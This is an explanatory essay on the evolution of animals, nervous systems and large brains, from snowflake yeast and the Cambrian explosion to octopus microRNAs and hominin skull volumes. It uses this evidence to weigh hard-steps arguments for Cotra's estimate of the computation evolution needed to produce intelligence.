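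## Animals and the first nervous systems

After the first eukaryotic cells appeared, some single-celled organisms evolved into animals, a transition often proposed as a hard step. Some animal cells then evolved into neurons, and Cotra's count starts with the first neurons.

### Many multicellular lineages, one group of animals

Multicellularity has evolved dozens of times, including in plants, fungi and several kinds of seaweed, but all living animals descend from a single multicellular ancestor. According to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, some researchers reject animal multicellularity as a hard step because multicellularity evolved so often. Others keep it because animals have distinctive cells and ecology. Animal cells lack rigid walls, so they can change shape and form muscles, and animals live by eating other organisms.

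Experiments with yeast show how quickly cells can start living in groups. In 2012, William Ratcliff and colleagues took single-celled brewer's yeast, let each culture stand for a few minutes every day and kept only the cells that sank fastest. Clusters sink faster than single cells, so this favoured mutants whose cells stayed together. Snowflake-shaped clusters can evolve this way in as little as seven days, according to *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*. They need only one mutation, which disables the gene *ACE2* and leaves daughter cells attached to their mothers.

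The snowflake shape also prevents a problem common in groups of unrelated cells, where some cells can benefit from the others' work without contributing. A snowflake grows until crowding snaps a branch, and every cell in the broken piece descends from the one at its base. The cells in a cluster are therefore nearly identical genetically, and selection can act on whole clusters.

*Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* describes the same procedure in a dairy yeast whose lineage separated from brewer's yeast about 100 million years ago. All ten populations evolved clusters within about 70 generations. By contrast, only one of Lenski's twelve populations of bacteria evolved the ability to use citrate.

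Large bodies took longer to evolve. Ozan Bozdag and colleagues (2023) continued the selection for 600 rounds, or about 3,000 generations, in three groups of yeast that each got energy in a different way. Only the lines that grew without oxygen evolved clusters visible to the naked eye, according to *Proteostatic tuning underpins the evolution of novel multicellular traits*. Their cells had changed from ovals to rods, which formed long, tangled branches. The clusters started out weaker than gelatin and ended up as strong as wood.

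*Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* reports a 20,000-fold increase in size and a 10,000-fold increase in toughness over 400 to 600 rounds. The yeast evolved tangled branches, looser packing, and stronger bonds between mother and daughter cells. Yeast that clump by sticking to their neighbours became large much more easily. But clumps can contain unrelated cells, and most researchers think complex bodies are more likely to evolve from groups that grow from a single cell.

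The snowflake yeast in these experiments lack most of what makes an animal, including specialised cells for digestion, movement and signalling. Yeasts also have multicellular fungi among their ancestors, so they may have kept genes that help cells live together. The experimenters selected for size every day for thousands of generations, and *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* stresses that this selection doesn't copy any particular pressure in nature. We can conclude that cells easily evolve into large groups when selection favours size, but not how long animals should take to evolve on a planet.

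### How fast the Cambrian explosion was

Nearly all the major animal groups enter the fossil record within perhaps 20 million years, around the start of the Cambrian. Some scientists have suggested that animals were then evolving hundreds or thousands of times faster than today. Lee, Soubrier and Edgecombe (2013), in *Rates of phenotypic and genomic evolution during the Cambrian explosion*, estimated the rate of evolution from living arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and crustaceans. Because good Cambrian fossils are too scattered to measure rates from directly, they built a family tree of living species, worked out how much anatomy and DNA had changed along each branch, and used fossils to date the branches.

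Lee and his colleagues found that anatomy changed about 4 times as fast during the Cambrian explosion as it did afterwards, and DNA about 5.5 times as fast. These estimates assume that arthropods began in the Ediacaran, the period just before the Cambrian, but moving their origin to 542 or 650 million years ago made little difference. In an article for The Conversation, *Evolution's big bang explained and it's slower than predicted*, Lee explained that evolving five times as fast for 20 million years produces 100 million years' worth of change. For comparison, whales and bats took perhaps 65 million years to diverge from a shrew-like ancestor.

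*Metazoan diversification characterized by elevated rates of evolution during the middle Ediacaran* (Guo, Roper-Smith and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to 16 major animal groups, using 203 genes and 2,232 anatomical traits. Genes changed fastest in the middle of the Ediacaran, and anatomy changed fastest around the end of that period. Peak rates were generally about ten times the background, but the branch leading to arthropods reached about 90 times the average, which suggests that arthropods aren't typical. The late peak in anatomical change appeared under three competing timescales. Guo and colleagues concluded that animals may have needed tens of millions of years of fairly fast evolution but no exceptional speed.

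The paper's evidence on nervous systems is weaker. The fastest changes in nervous-system traits fall on a few short branches, where rates are hard to estimate. The paper also dates the peak in these rates inconsistently, to the middle Ediacaran, the late Ediacaran and the early Cambrian.

The comparison with later times may exaggerate the burst. About two-thirds of the lineages that Guo and colleagues sampled had already separated by 500 Ma, so most of their later branches are long, and averaging over a long branch hides any bursts within it. Guo and colleagues have no confidence in the apparent slowdown after about 500 to 400 Ma, and they think Lee's study has the same problem.

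Budd and Mann (2020) raised another problem in *Survival and selection biases in early animal evolution*. Groups that end up unusually large, as arthropods did, tend to have branched unusually often at the start, which can happen by chance. When Budd and Mann reanalysed Lee's data, they found that the amount of change per new branch was constant over time, so the burst of change closely matches the burst of branching. The match may arise because change accompanies branching, because arthropods are older than the main analysis assumed, or because the method handles early bursts badly.

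#### Clocks and missing fossils

Molecular clocks usually put the origin of animals well before the Cambrian. *Independent origins of spicules reconcile paleontological and molecular evidence*, for example, dates the origin of sponges to between 615 and 579 Ma, and one of the timescales that Guo and colleagues tested puts the first animals before 635 Ma. The fossils start later. Budd and Mann listed the first appearance of five groups, each of which belongs to the one before it:

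| First evidence in the rocks | Date |
|---|---|
| Fossils of animals or their close relatives | 571 Ma |
| Tracks of an organism with muscles | 566 Ma |
| Tracks that look like those of bilaterians, animals with a left and a right side | about 555 Ma |
| Burrows that may come from members of living bilaterian groups | about 545 Ma |
| Definite fossils of living bilaterian groups | about 535 Ma |

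These groups appear in the fossil record in the order in which they must have evolved. Budd and Mann simulated 100,000 fossil records and found that this match would be very unlikely if fossils typically lagged more than about 10 million years behind the groups' true origins.

Budd and Mann also showed how molecular clocks could give dates that are too old. They simulated 40 family trees, each 100 million years old, and dated them with standard software. The software overestimated the ages of trees that had produced more species than expected. If a group began at 545 Ma and grew to twice its expected size, they would expect the software to date it to about 625 Ma. About one group in ten is at least that large by chance. The error shrinks with more genetic data, and they tested only one program on simplified data. The bias might explain the gap between clocks and fossils, but they didn't show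 that it does.

Some early history is certainly missing from the fossil record. Paterson, Edgecombe and Lee point out in *Trilobite evolutionary rates constrain the duration of the Cambrian explosion* that trilobites appear abruptly at about 521 Ma, already diverse and different from region to region. According to Guo and colleagues, Paterson's analysis also showed that trilobites were by then evolving at a near-normal rate, so the burst of rapid evolution was mostly over before the first trilobite fossils.

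### Old genes and new ones

Genomes show what evolution had to add to a single-celled organism to make an animal. In *Reconstruction of the ancestral metazoan genome reveals an increase in genomic novelty*, Paps and Holland (2018) compared 44 animal genomes with 18 from other eukaryotes. They used software to sort about 1.5 million proteins into groups with similar sequences. They counted a group as new in the animals' common ancestor if that ancestor had it and none of the other organisms did.

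An estimated 1,189 new gene groups appeared at the base of the animals, compared with between 340 and 399 at each of three earlier branching points. They made up 19% of the first animal's gene groups, and many of them help control other genes or carry signals between cells. If comb jellies were the first animals to branch off, the estimate falls to 782, which is still about twice the number at each earlier point.

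Only 25 of the new groups survive in at least 43 of the 44 animal genomes. Eight of these belong to the Wnt and TGF-beta signalling systems, which may have helped the first animals form a body with distinct ends.

If a copy of an old gene changes enough, the software puts it in a new group, so a new group is not necessarily a gene built from scratch. *Reconstruction of protein domain evolution using single-cell amplified genomes of uncultured choanoflagellates* found that most new genes at the base of the animal family tree came from copying genes and rearranging parts of proteins. This is the quicker kind of search that Chatterjee and colleagues described.

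The count of new genes also depends on which relatives have been sequenced. Choanoflagellates, single-celled organisms that are the closest living relatives of animals, have a gene from the POU family, one of Paps and Holland's 25. *Dynamics of genomic innovation in the unicellular ancestry of animals* found an earlier burst of gene diversity in the common ancestor of animals and several single-celled groups, including genes that control other genes and genes that stick cells together. Much of what animals use to build bodies therefore evolved in single-celled organisms, presumably for other purposes.

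Paps and Holland gave two explanations for the burst of new genes at the base of the animals. In the "stew" version, new genes arose at a steady rate along an unusually long branch. In the "popcorn" version, many arose in a short time or fewer than usual were lost. They considered the long branch less likely because other genetic evidence doesn't generally show one, but they couldn't rule it out. Neither explanation requires a single improbable event.

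Animals have also lost many genes. Of the 6,331 gene groups that Paps and Holland traced to the first animal, only 922 remain in nearly all the animal genomes they compared. The lineage leading to the first animal had already lost about 500 older groups. So if a living animal lacks a feature, its ancestors may still have had it.

### Sponges or comb jellies

Neurons are found in bilaterians, cnidarians (jellyfish, corals and their relatives) and comb jellies, which are transparent predators that swim by beating rows of tiny hairs. Sponges have none, and neither do placozoans, which are microscopic flat animals. If sponges were the first to branch off from other animals, neurons could have evolved once, after the split. If comb jellies were first, either neurons evolved twice or sponges lost them.

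Most zoologists assumed that sponges were the first group to branch off from other animals until 2008, when Casey Dunn and colleagues found that comb jellies were. Scientific American's *What were the first animals?* describes how the debate has gone back and forth since. The first two branches may have separated within 5 million years of each other, leaving little time for genetic differences to build up. Roughly 600 million years of later changes have hidden most of those differences. The answer can depend on which species a study includes and how it models genetic change.

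#### The evidence from chromosomes

In *Ancient gene linkages support ctenophores as sister to other animals*, Schultz, Haddock and colleagues (2023) looked at which genes share a chromosome. In animals, only about 1% of genes move to another chromosome every 40 million years. Occasionally two chromosomes fuse, and later rearrangements mix their genes, like two packs of cards shuffled together. The two sets of genes are very unlikely to separate again, so animals with the same mixture probably inherited it from a common ancestor.

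To find out which arrangement came first, Schultz and colleagues also mapped the chromosomes of three single-celled relatives of animals. They found seven cases where two sets of genes are on separate chromosomes in comb jellies and in at least one single-celled relative, but on the same chromosome in sponges, cnidarians and bilaterians. In four of the seven, the two sets of genes had also mixed together in sponges. No case supported sponges as the first branch. The simplest explanation is that the fusions happened in an ancestor of all animals except comb jellies.

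Copley (2025), in *Sponges, ctenophores, and the statistical significance of syntenies*, argues that many of these matches could be due to chance. The sets contain only 5 to 29 genes each. To check for chance matches, Schultz and colleagues independently shuffled the genes of all four species in each comparison. But related animals already have similar chromosomes, so agreement among them is less surprising than independent shuffling implies. Copley demonstrated the problem by adding a copy of one species under a new name. The copy added no information, but it made large matches much rarer in the shuffled data, so any real match would have looked more significant.

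He then treated the animals' shared arrangement as a unit and compared it with each single-celled relative. Only three of the seven fusions still had significant support on both sides, and in two of those three the genes have hardly mixed in sponges. This removes much of the strongest evidence that comb jellies came first, though it doesn't show that sponges did.

#### The 2025 case for sponges

*Integrative phylogenomics positions sponges at the root of the animal tree* (Steenwyk and King, 2025) reports 785 tests on new data and ten published datasets, with results that favoured sponges. Dunn and colleagues then found errors in the analysis, and *Science* retracted the paper in February 2026 at its authors' request. According to the journal's notice, *Retraction of Research Article* (Thorp, 2026), unequal numbers of sponges and comb jellies had biased one of the scores, and the software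 could not properly handle one step of the analysis. Dunn says the corrected data strongly support comb jellies.

Other evidence that sponges branched first does not depend on that paper. *Exploring genome gene content and morphological analysis to test recalcitrant nodes* compared which gene families each animal has, rather than sequences, and gave sponges a 99% probability of branching first when it included all its species. Spang and Pisani (2026), in *Toward a genomic understanding of the tree of life*, reviewed the dispute after the retraction and Copley's critique. They concluded that the only certainty is that the debate is far from over. Pisani had earlier argued against the comb-jelly tree, but the record of reversals supports their conclusion.

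### Did neurons evolve once or twice?

The neurons of comb jellies are unusual enough to make it plausible that they evolved separately from those of other animals. In a nerve net beneath the skin, they are fused together instead of meeting at synapses. Comb jellies also have many signalling molecules that no other animals have, and early genetic studies failed to find the usual markers of neurons in them, according to *Neural connectome of the ctenophore statocyst*. Researchers identified distinct types of neuron only when they searched for the molecules from which comb jellies make their signals. *Independent origins of neurons and synapses* argues that neurons evolved twice.

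These differences could also have built up after a single origin, since comb jellies have evolved separately for more than half a billion years. Schultz and colleagues, who favour the comb-jelly tree, leave both possibilities open. They note that sponges have chemical-releasing cells and many of the proteins that neurons use to send signals, which might be remnants of a lost nervous system or parts that existed before neurons. Four of Paps and Holland's 25 widely kept gene groups are also linked to nervous systems, although sponges and placozoans have no neurons.

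The neurons of cnidarians and bilaterians are almost certainly related, but *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* calls their relationship to comb-jelly neurons unclear. Knowing whether sponges or comb jellies branched off first would not settle the question. If sponges did, comb jellies could still have evolved neurons separately from the ancestors of cnidarians and bilaterians. If comb jellies did, either neurons evolved twice or they evolved once and were later lost in some lineages, as *Molecular and electrophysiological properties underlying calcium signaling in muscle cells of ctenophores* explains.

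A second origin would be evidence that neurons evolve easily. If neurons took a trillion years to evolve on average, the chance of a second origin within 100 million years of the first would be about one in 10,000. But both lineages would have inherited from a common ancestor the same genes for signalling and releasing chemicals. Two origins would therefore show that neurons evolve easily from those genes, not that the genes themselves evolved easily.

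### What this means for a count that starts with neurons

The uncertain date of the first neurons hardly affects Cotra's estimate. If they appeared at 550 Ma or 800 Ma instead of 600 Ma, her total would change by at most a third, which is far less than the uncertainty about the number of nematodes.

Even if the origin of neurons was extremely lucky, that wouldn't raise her ceiling, because engineers don't have to repeat it. Artificial neural networks start with simple units that combine incoming signals and pass on a result. The origin of animals matters even less to engineers, since software doesn't need cells that stick together.

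If the origin of animals or of nervous systems was a hard step, fewer hard steps could have come later. If there were four in all, and they were the origins of life, the eukaryotic cell, animals and people, none fell between the first neurons and the arrival of people. But we can't tell from the dates whether the origin of animals was a hard step, and the genetic evidence suggests that animals were at least partly assembled from older parts.

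Luck could still matter if, as Shulman and Bostrom worried, only a rare kind of nervous system can evolve into a human-level brain. If comb jellies evolved neurons separately, their lineage has had about as much time as ours to evolve a central nervous system and has not done so. This is weak evidence that their kind of nervous system can't evolve into a human-level brain, since many bilaterians have small brains or none, and a drifting predator may have little use for a large one. But such a limit would matter for Cotra's estimate, unlike the origin of neurons, because the search she is trying to measure includes finding a design that can evolve into a human-level brain.

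## Large brains in separate lineages

The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very simple nervous system. Nematodes and earthworms also descend from it and still have simple nervous systems. But octopuses, crows, parrots and elephants evolved large brains and complex learning outside our own line of ancestry.

Shulman and Bostrom treat these other cases as good evidence about how hard complex brains are to evolve, because our existence did not require any of them. If a lineage that started with a worm's nervous system needed a trillion years, on average, to evolve a complex brain, any one lineage would have about a 1 in 1,800 chance of doing so in 560 million years. Even with a hundred separate lineages, the chance that one besides our own would succeed is only about 5%.

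### What the clever animals can do

Octopuses use tools, remember what they learn and communicate by sight. For their body size, they have more nervous tissue than fish or reptiles.

Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to pull a bucket of food out of a vertical tube. Wild crows make tools from sticks and leaves, and they deceive other birds to protect their hidden food. American Scientist's *Bird Brain Evolution* (2021) describes ravens that worked out that dropping a particular key into a tube would earn them a treat, and a grey parrot named Alex that learned to count and used more than 100 words. Elephants use tools, have a sense of number and can recognise themselves in a mirror. Shulman and Bostrom cite a review that describes elephants as comparable to the non-human great apes.

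These animals share different ancestors with us:

| Animals | Last common ancestor with humans | What the ancestor was like |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | at least 560 Ma | A tiny worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system |
| Crows, ravens and parrots | about 300 Ma | An early land vertebrate that already had a vertebrate brain |
| Elephants | 80–100 Ma | A small early mammal |

Shulman and Bostrom put the split from elephants at about 100 Ma, and *Placental crises* gives the wider range. Crows and elephants inherited a vertebrate brain, so they are evidence only about the later part of the route to intelligence, while octopuses are evidence about the whole route from the worm onward.

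### How octopuses grew large brains

The octopus brain has more than 30 lobes, and the central nervous system has about 200 million cells, according to *Cell type diversity in a developing octopus brain*. That is about the number of neurons in a tree shrew's brain. The basic layout is still that of a mollusc, and most of the octopus's protein-coding genes resemble those of its relatives. Its ancestors also did not undergo a whole-genome duplication, which would have supplied many spare genes.

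The difference may lie in how octopuses control their genes. To make a protein, a cell copies the gene into a strand of messenger RNA. MicroRNAs are much shorter strands that attach to messenger RNA and usually reduce how much protein the cell makes from it. Zolotarov, Fromm and colleagues measured the RNA in 18 tissues of the common octopus in *MicroRNAs are deeply linked to the emergence of the complex octopus brain* (2022). To avoid counting stray fragments, they accepted a new microRNA only if they also found it in a second octopus species, whose lineage split from the common octopus's about 50 million years ago.

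Octopuses have gained 90 families of microRNA since their ancestors split from those of oysters, while one genus of oysters gained five in the same time. Octopuses now have 138 families, compared with 107 in chickens and 100 in zebrafish. The only comparable expansions happened in vertebrates.

Of the 90 new microRNA families, 43 also occur in squid but not in the nautilus, a shelled relative with a simpler nervous system. Most of these 43 are more active in nervous tissue than anywhere else. The places where the new microRNAs attach have also changed less than similar stretches of RNA, which suggests that the microRNAs do something useful.

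Zolotarov and colleagues suggest that complex brains may require many microRNAs. But they have only two cases, vertebrates and the group that includes octopuses, and they did not test the effect of removing the new microRNAs from an octopus. A later review, *miRNA regulation in brain tissue space*, still describes the link as a correlation. Zolotarov and colleagues also found that RNA editing, which is extensive in octopuses and which some researchers thought explained their intelligence, rarely affected microRNAs or the places where they attach.

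Octopuses differ from other molluscs in two further ways that may have helped their brains grow. Extensive genome rearrangement in the ancestors of octopuses and squid created hundreds of new clusters of neighbouring genes. *Emergence of novel cephalopod gene regulation and expression through large-scale genome reorganization* reports that one set of these clusters is especially active in the nervous system. Octopuses also have many extra genes for protocadherins, proteins that help build the nervous system. Vertebrates gained extra protocadherin genes independently, as *The Cephalopod Large Brain Enigma* explains, while fruit flies have none.

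Octopuses and vertebrates therefore evolved large brains through separate genetic changes. Both may have needed similar kinds of change, but if so, those changes evolved twice.

### Did birds and mammals inherit the same forebrain?

In mammals, much of the thinking happens in the neocortex, a six-layered sheet of neurons that covers the forebrain. Birds lack this sheet, and the corresponding part of their forebrain, the pallium, consists mostly of clusters of neurons. If birds and mammals inherited the circuits for complex thought from their common ancestor, their intelligence is weaker evidence that such circuits evolve easily than if each lineage had evolved them separately.

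*A common developmental plan for neocortical gene-expressing neurons in the pallium* compared chickens and softshell turtles with mammals and concluded that their common ancestor already had the neuron types found in different layers of the neocortex. On this view, these neurons came to be stacked in layers in mammals and arranged side by side in the ancestors of birds and reptiles. Some neurons match closely between birds and mammals. In zebra finches, one region of the pallium receives signals from the thalamus, which relays sensory information, and its neurons use the gene *Rorβ*. Neurons in the fourth layer of the mammalian neocortex do the same, according to *Evolving Roles of Notch Signaling in Cortical Development*.

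*Evolution of Pallial Areas and Networks Involved in Sociality* disagrees, noting that the bird region usually compared with the neocortex grows from a different part of the embryonic forebrain. A comparison of more than 5,000 genes also mostly failed to match adult regions in birds and reptiles with regions in mammals. If this is right, the similar neurons may have evolved separately to do similar jobs.

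Some of this evidence is compatible. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* added geckos and turtles to the comparison and concluded that the common ancestor probably had all the main subdivisions of the pallium, which each lineage then changed in its own way. Turtles and geckos inherited these subdivisions too but did not evolve brains like a crow's, so the inherited subdivisions may have been necessary for a crow's brain but were not sufficient.

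Some of the wiring may be much older. *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution* traces the basic connections of the neocortex back to the earliest vertebrates. But *Non-thalamic origin of zebrafish sensory nuclei implies convergent evolution of visual pathways* found that bony fish evolved their route from the eyes to the forebrain separately from the one in birds and mammals, so similar wiring in two living animals does not prove that they inherited it from a common ancestor.

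### When brains grew

Large animals tend to have large brains, so biologists usually adjust brain size for body size. One measure is the encephalization quotient (EQ), which is an animal's actual brain size divided by the size expected for its body. Mammals of the Mesozoic, the age of dinosaurs that ended 66 million years ago, had an EQ of about 0.25, according to *Necdin*, while people have an EQ above 7.

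Mammals' relative brain size did not rise steadily after the dinosaurs died out. In *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction*, Bertrand, Shelley and colleagues used 34 new CT scans of fossils to measure the space that each brain had filled. The fossils came from the Paleocene, the 10 million years after the extinction, and the Eocene, which followed it. They found that mammals had smaller brains for their size in the Paleocene than in the Mesozoic, because their bodies grew faster than their brains.

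Relative brain size then rose independently in several Eocene groups, including early relatives of horses, whales, dogs, rodents and primates. Most of the growth was in the neocortex and a region that helps control eye movements, while the regions for smell did not grow in the same way. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that survivors of the extinction first gained most from becoming larger, because the loss of the dinosaurs had left many ways of life open. They also suggest that larger brains became useful later, as ecosystems filled up and competition increased.

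Early relatives of mammals had bursts of brain growth in the Mesozoic, linked to a better sense of smell and the origin of the neocortex, though rates of change were then stable for most of the era. It is hard to tell how much the extinction itself contributed, because evolution sped up at or near the origin of placental mammals (those, like us, that nourish their young through a placenta), which may have come before the extinction.

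#### Separate routes to the largest brains

Comparisons across species also suggest that brain evolution changed around the time of the extinction. In *The evolution of mammalian brain size*, Smaers, Rothman and colleagues (2021) compared brain and body mass in more than 1,400 living and extinct mammals. When they plotted both on logarithmic scales, the mammals fell into 30 groups with different lines. The slope of each line shows how quickly brain mass rises with body mass. Most of the early changes in slope happened close to 66 million years ago, and several more close to 23 million years ago.

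The mammals with the largest brains evolved them in different ways. In the ancestors of elephants, bodies grew much larger and brains grew even faster. In dolphins, brains grew while bodies shrank. *Recurrent loss of HMGCS2 shows that ketogenesis is not essential* reports that *Moeritherium*, an early relative of elephants, had a brain about a fifth of the size expected for its body. It also reports that the encephalization quotient (EQ), the ratio of actual to expected brain size, rose from 1.4 in the ancestor of whales to 3.7 in dolphins.

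Ksepka, Balanoff and colleagues (2020) ran a similar analysis of more than 2,000 birds and their dinosaur relatives in *Tempo and Pattern of Avian Brain Size Evolution*. Relative brain size did not jump when flight evolved. The major changes came soon after the extinction, when several groups of birds evolved smaller bodies but their brains shrank less. Parrots' bodies mostly kept shrinking, while crows' bodies and brains both grew, with brains growing faster. A longer period of brain development explains a similar change in the fossil relatives of modern humans. *Dinosaur palaeoneurology* notes that nobody knows whether it also explains the change in birds.

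#### Steady growth or release by events?

In *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024) dispute the changes in slope. They found that a single curve fits 1,504 mammals better than separate straight lines for each group. Brain mass rises less steeply with body mass in large animals than in small ones, so a straight line fitted to small mammals will be steeper than one fitted to large mammals. If Venditti and colleagues are right, the cluster of changes near 66 million years ago may mostly reflect the sizes of the animals in each group rather than a new relationship between brain and body. The paper leaves open whether birds follow a similar curve.

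The main findings from fossils do not depend on those slopes. Venditti and colleagues also found that relative brain size changed at very different speeds in different lineages, and about 16 times as fast as usual on the branch leading to living elephants. They found a sustained trend towards larger brains only in rodents, carnivores and, most strongly, primates. The trend in primates lasted more than 55 million years. Brain mass increased along over 80% of the branches of the primate family tree, while body mass increased along fewer than 65%.

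The record fits neither a general trend towards intelligence nor a single release from constraints at the extinction. The extinction probably gave mammals new opportunities, but their relative brain size fell for the next 10 million years, and most groups had no lasting upward trend after that. The largest brains in both mammals and birds may date only from the last 23 million years. Primates come closest to a steady increase, and nobody has explained why they differed.

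### Five kinds of nervous system

Brain size is a poor guide to how a brain works. In *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) instead compared how information moves through nervous systems. They propose that computational architecture, meaning the basic operations, memory and information routes available to a brain, has undergone at least five major changes.

| Architecture | Examples | How information moves | What it made possible |
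|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | Hydra, jellyfish | Locally, through a diffuse net | Fast coordination of larger bodies and simple learning |
| Centralised | Flatworms, nematodes | Mostly one way, from senses to brain to muscles | Combining several senses and controlling limbs |
| Recurrent | Insects | In loops that feed results back | Working memory and learning about events separated in time |
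| Laminated | Vertebrates, octopuses and their relatives | Through several loops that run in parallel and interact | Predicting the results of actions over different timescales |
| Reflective | Humans | Along routes that the brain can itself represent and change | Efficient use of symbolic language and learning better ways to solve problems |

Barron and colleagues suggest how such changes could evolve without foresight, even though most of the benefits come later. They propose that each new architecture first spread because it did an old job with fewer resources, and only later allowed abilities that the old one could not support. A central hub, for example, needs fewer connections than a network that joins every part to every other. A loop can use the same neurons several times, which may take less energy than adding more layers.

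This would make large steps in intelligence possible through ordinary natural selection. It also fits the octopus evidence, because if the common ancestor of vertebrates and octopuses was a simple worm, the two groups must have evolved the laminated architecture separately. The reflective architecture is the only one on the list that Barron and colleagues find in only one species.

Their account is speculative, as they acknowledge, because brains do not fossilise and nobody can watch these changes happen. The categories are also broad. A goldfish and a crow both have laminated brains, so lamination alone cannot explain why crows are so much better at solving problems.

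### What clever animals leave open

Separate origins make it unlikely that evolution needed extraordinary luck to get from a simple nervous system to a brain like a crow's or an elephant's. They leave more room for luck elsewhere. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, gives three possible explanations for the clever animals we see:

- Human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily from a worm-like ancestor.
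- Clever animals evolve easily, but getting from them to people is a hard step.
- The worm-like ancestor had a rare kind of nervous system that was unusually easy to build on.

#### A lucky ancestor

Eyes evolved in many separate lineages, and those of people, octopuses and flies are very different. But all three use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same control genes, such as *PAX6*, which their common ancestor already had. As with neurons, the many separate origins of eyes would not show that the shared genes were easy to evolve.

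Brains may depend on a similar inheritance. One possible example is the protocadherin genes, a family that expanded in both octopuses and vertebrates. The inheritance could have been necessary for large brains, but it was not enough by itself, because oysters and nematodes descend from the same ancestor and never evolved them.

Shulman and Bostrom think luck of this kind could matter for AI if it affected the design of early neurons. Computer models of single neurons make good predictions, but they may leave out something subtle that brains need. Any such luck would have come more than 560 million years ago, around the start of Cotra's count or earlier.

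#### Brains that cannot grow

A clever animal's brain might also be of a kind that could not evolve general intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare such brains to chess programs, which beat people at chess but cannot easily be turned into general intelligences. An octopus has about 1/400 as many cells in its central nervous system as a person has neurons in the brain, and we do not know whether its kind of brain would still work well if it were far larger.

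Some evidence suggests that brain designs differ in how easily they can be enlarged. Smaers and colleagues suggest that the clusters of neurons in a bird's forebrain may be harder to enlarge than a mammal's sheet of neurons. Brain size alone is a poor guide to ability. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, sperm whale brains can weigh over 9 kilograms. That is more than six times the weight of a human brain.

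One reason is that neurons vary in size. Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014), in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, compared 41 mammal species and concluded that early mammals packed neurons less densely as their brains grew. Doubling the number of neurons in such a brain requires more than twice the volume. Primates largely avoid this loss of density, which may help explain why they have so many neurons for the size of their brains.

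We can't conclude that only primate brains could have reached human-level intelligence. Flying birds have to keep their weight down, and most octopuses live for only a year or two, so neither may have benefited much from a larger brain. We can't tell from living animals whether brain design or way of life limited their intelligence.

#### One trigger for several lineages

If the extinction 66 million years ago made large brains possible in both birds and mammals, then crows, elephants and people all benefited from the same chance event, and they would be weaker evidence that clever animals would evolve on another planet. This objection applies less to octopuses. Squid and octopuses separated nearly 300 million years ago but share more than 50 of the new microRNA genes, so some of the changes linked to their nervous systems happened long before the extinction, though we do not know how large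 their brains were then.

Shulman and Bostrom also point out that luck with geology or meteor impacts is unlikely to matter to AI designers. Engineers can select for intelligence without waiting for an event like the asteroid impact that killed off the dinosaurs.

#### Only one human-level species

No other lineage has reached human-level intelligence, but that may not mean the last stage is hard. Shulman and Bostrom note that the first species to get there may prevent others from following. People have already caused mass extinctions and taken over the role of dominant tool user. Because of this effect, the first species to ask how hard the last stage is would usually be alone, even if that stage is easy.

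We can still learn a little from how long lineages have had very large brains without reaching human-level intelligence. As a rough illustration, suppose six lineages have had such brains for about 17 million years each, or 100 million years in total. If a lineage like this took 20 million years on average to reach human-level intelligence, the chance that none of the six would have done so by now is less than 1%. The last stage, from very large brains to human-level intelligence, was therefore probably not very quick.

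Human-level intelligence could take a long time to evolve in any one lineage and still be likely to evolve somewhere on a planet. If it took a lineage a billion years on average, six lineages that survived for another billion years would almost certainly produce at least one human-level species. If it took a trillion years, they would have less than a 1% chance. On the few planets where such a species evolved, its members could see clever animals but no equals, just as we do.

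## The human lineage

Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about 6 million years ago, so the last stage in the evolution of human-level intelligence took a little over 0.1% of the Earth's history. Some forecasters infer from this speed that a machine as intelligent as a chimpanzee would be close to human level. Others think it shows only that natural selection had not previously favored the abilities that make people so powerful. Both inferences depend on what changed in those 6 million years and how much luck it took.

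### Seven million years of skulls

Members of our branch since the split are called hominins. Researchers estimate the size of their brains from the space inside the skull. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* puts the earliest hominins at around 350 millilitres (ml), slightly below today's great apes, and people near the end of the last ice age at an average of 1,499 ml. The average today is about 1,350 ml. The shrinkage happened within the last 10,000 years, according to data cited in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*

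The averages below come from *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (Miller, Barton and Nunn, 2019). The paper predicts each hominin's brain size from its body weight, using the brain sizes, body weights and family tree of other primates.

| Species | Skulls | Average volume (ml) | Predicted volume (ml) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
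| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 6 | 458 | 289 | 59% |
| *Australopithecus africanus* | 8 | 464 | 295 | 57% |
| *Homo habilis* | 6 | 609 | 307 | 98% |
| *Homo erectus* | 40 | 969 | 438 | 121% |
| Neanderthals | 23 | 1,426 | 474 | 201% |
| *Homo sapiens* (fossils) | 66 | 1,478 | 438 | 238% |

By this measure, hominin brains were already unusually large before our own genus, *Homo*, appeared. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* uses a different trend line for primates and finds that *Australopithecus* fits it comfortably, and that relative brain size turned steeply upward when *Homo* appeared about 2.5 million years ago. In both analyses, most of the growth came after that point.

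Large brains did not evolve in every branch of *Homo*. *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on an Indonesian island until about 50,000 years ago, had a brain of about 430 ml and still made sophisticated tools, as *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* notes. *Homo naledi*, with a brain of 465 to 610 ml, lived in southern Africa while Neanderthals lived elsewhere.

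Brain size also seems to have grown in bursts. In *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, Philip Gingerich grouped skulls into 100,000-year periods. He found little change from 3.2 to 2.0 Ma, growth until 1.5 Ma, little change until 0.7 Ma, and growth again until about 10,000 years ago. A trend line through his data in *Through Time and Across Traits* rises at about 0.4 darwins, which doubles brain size every 1.7 million years.

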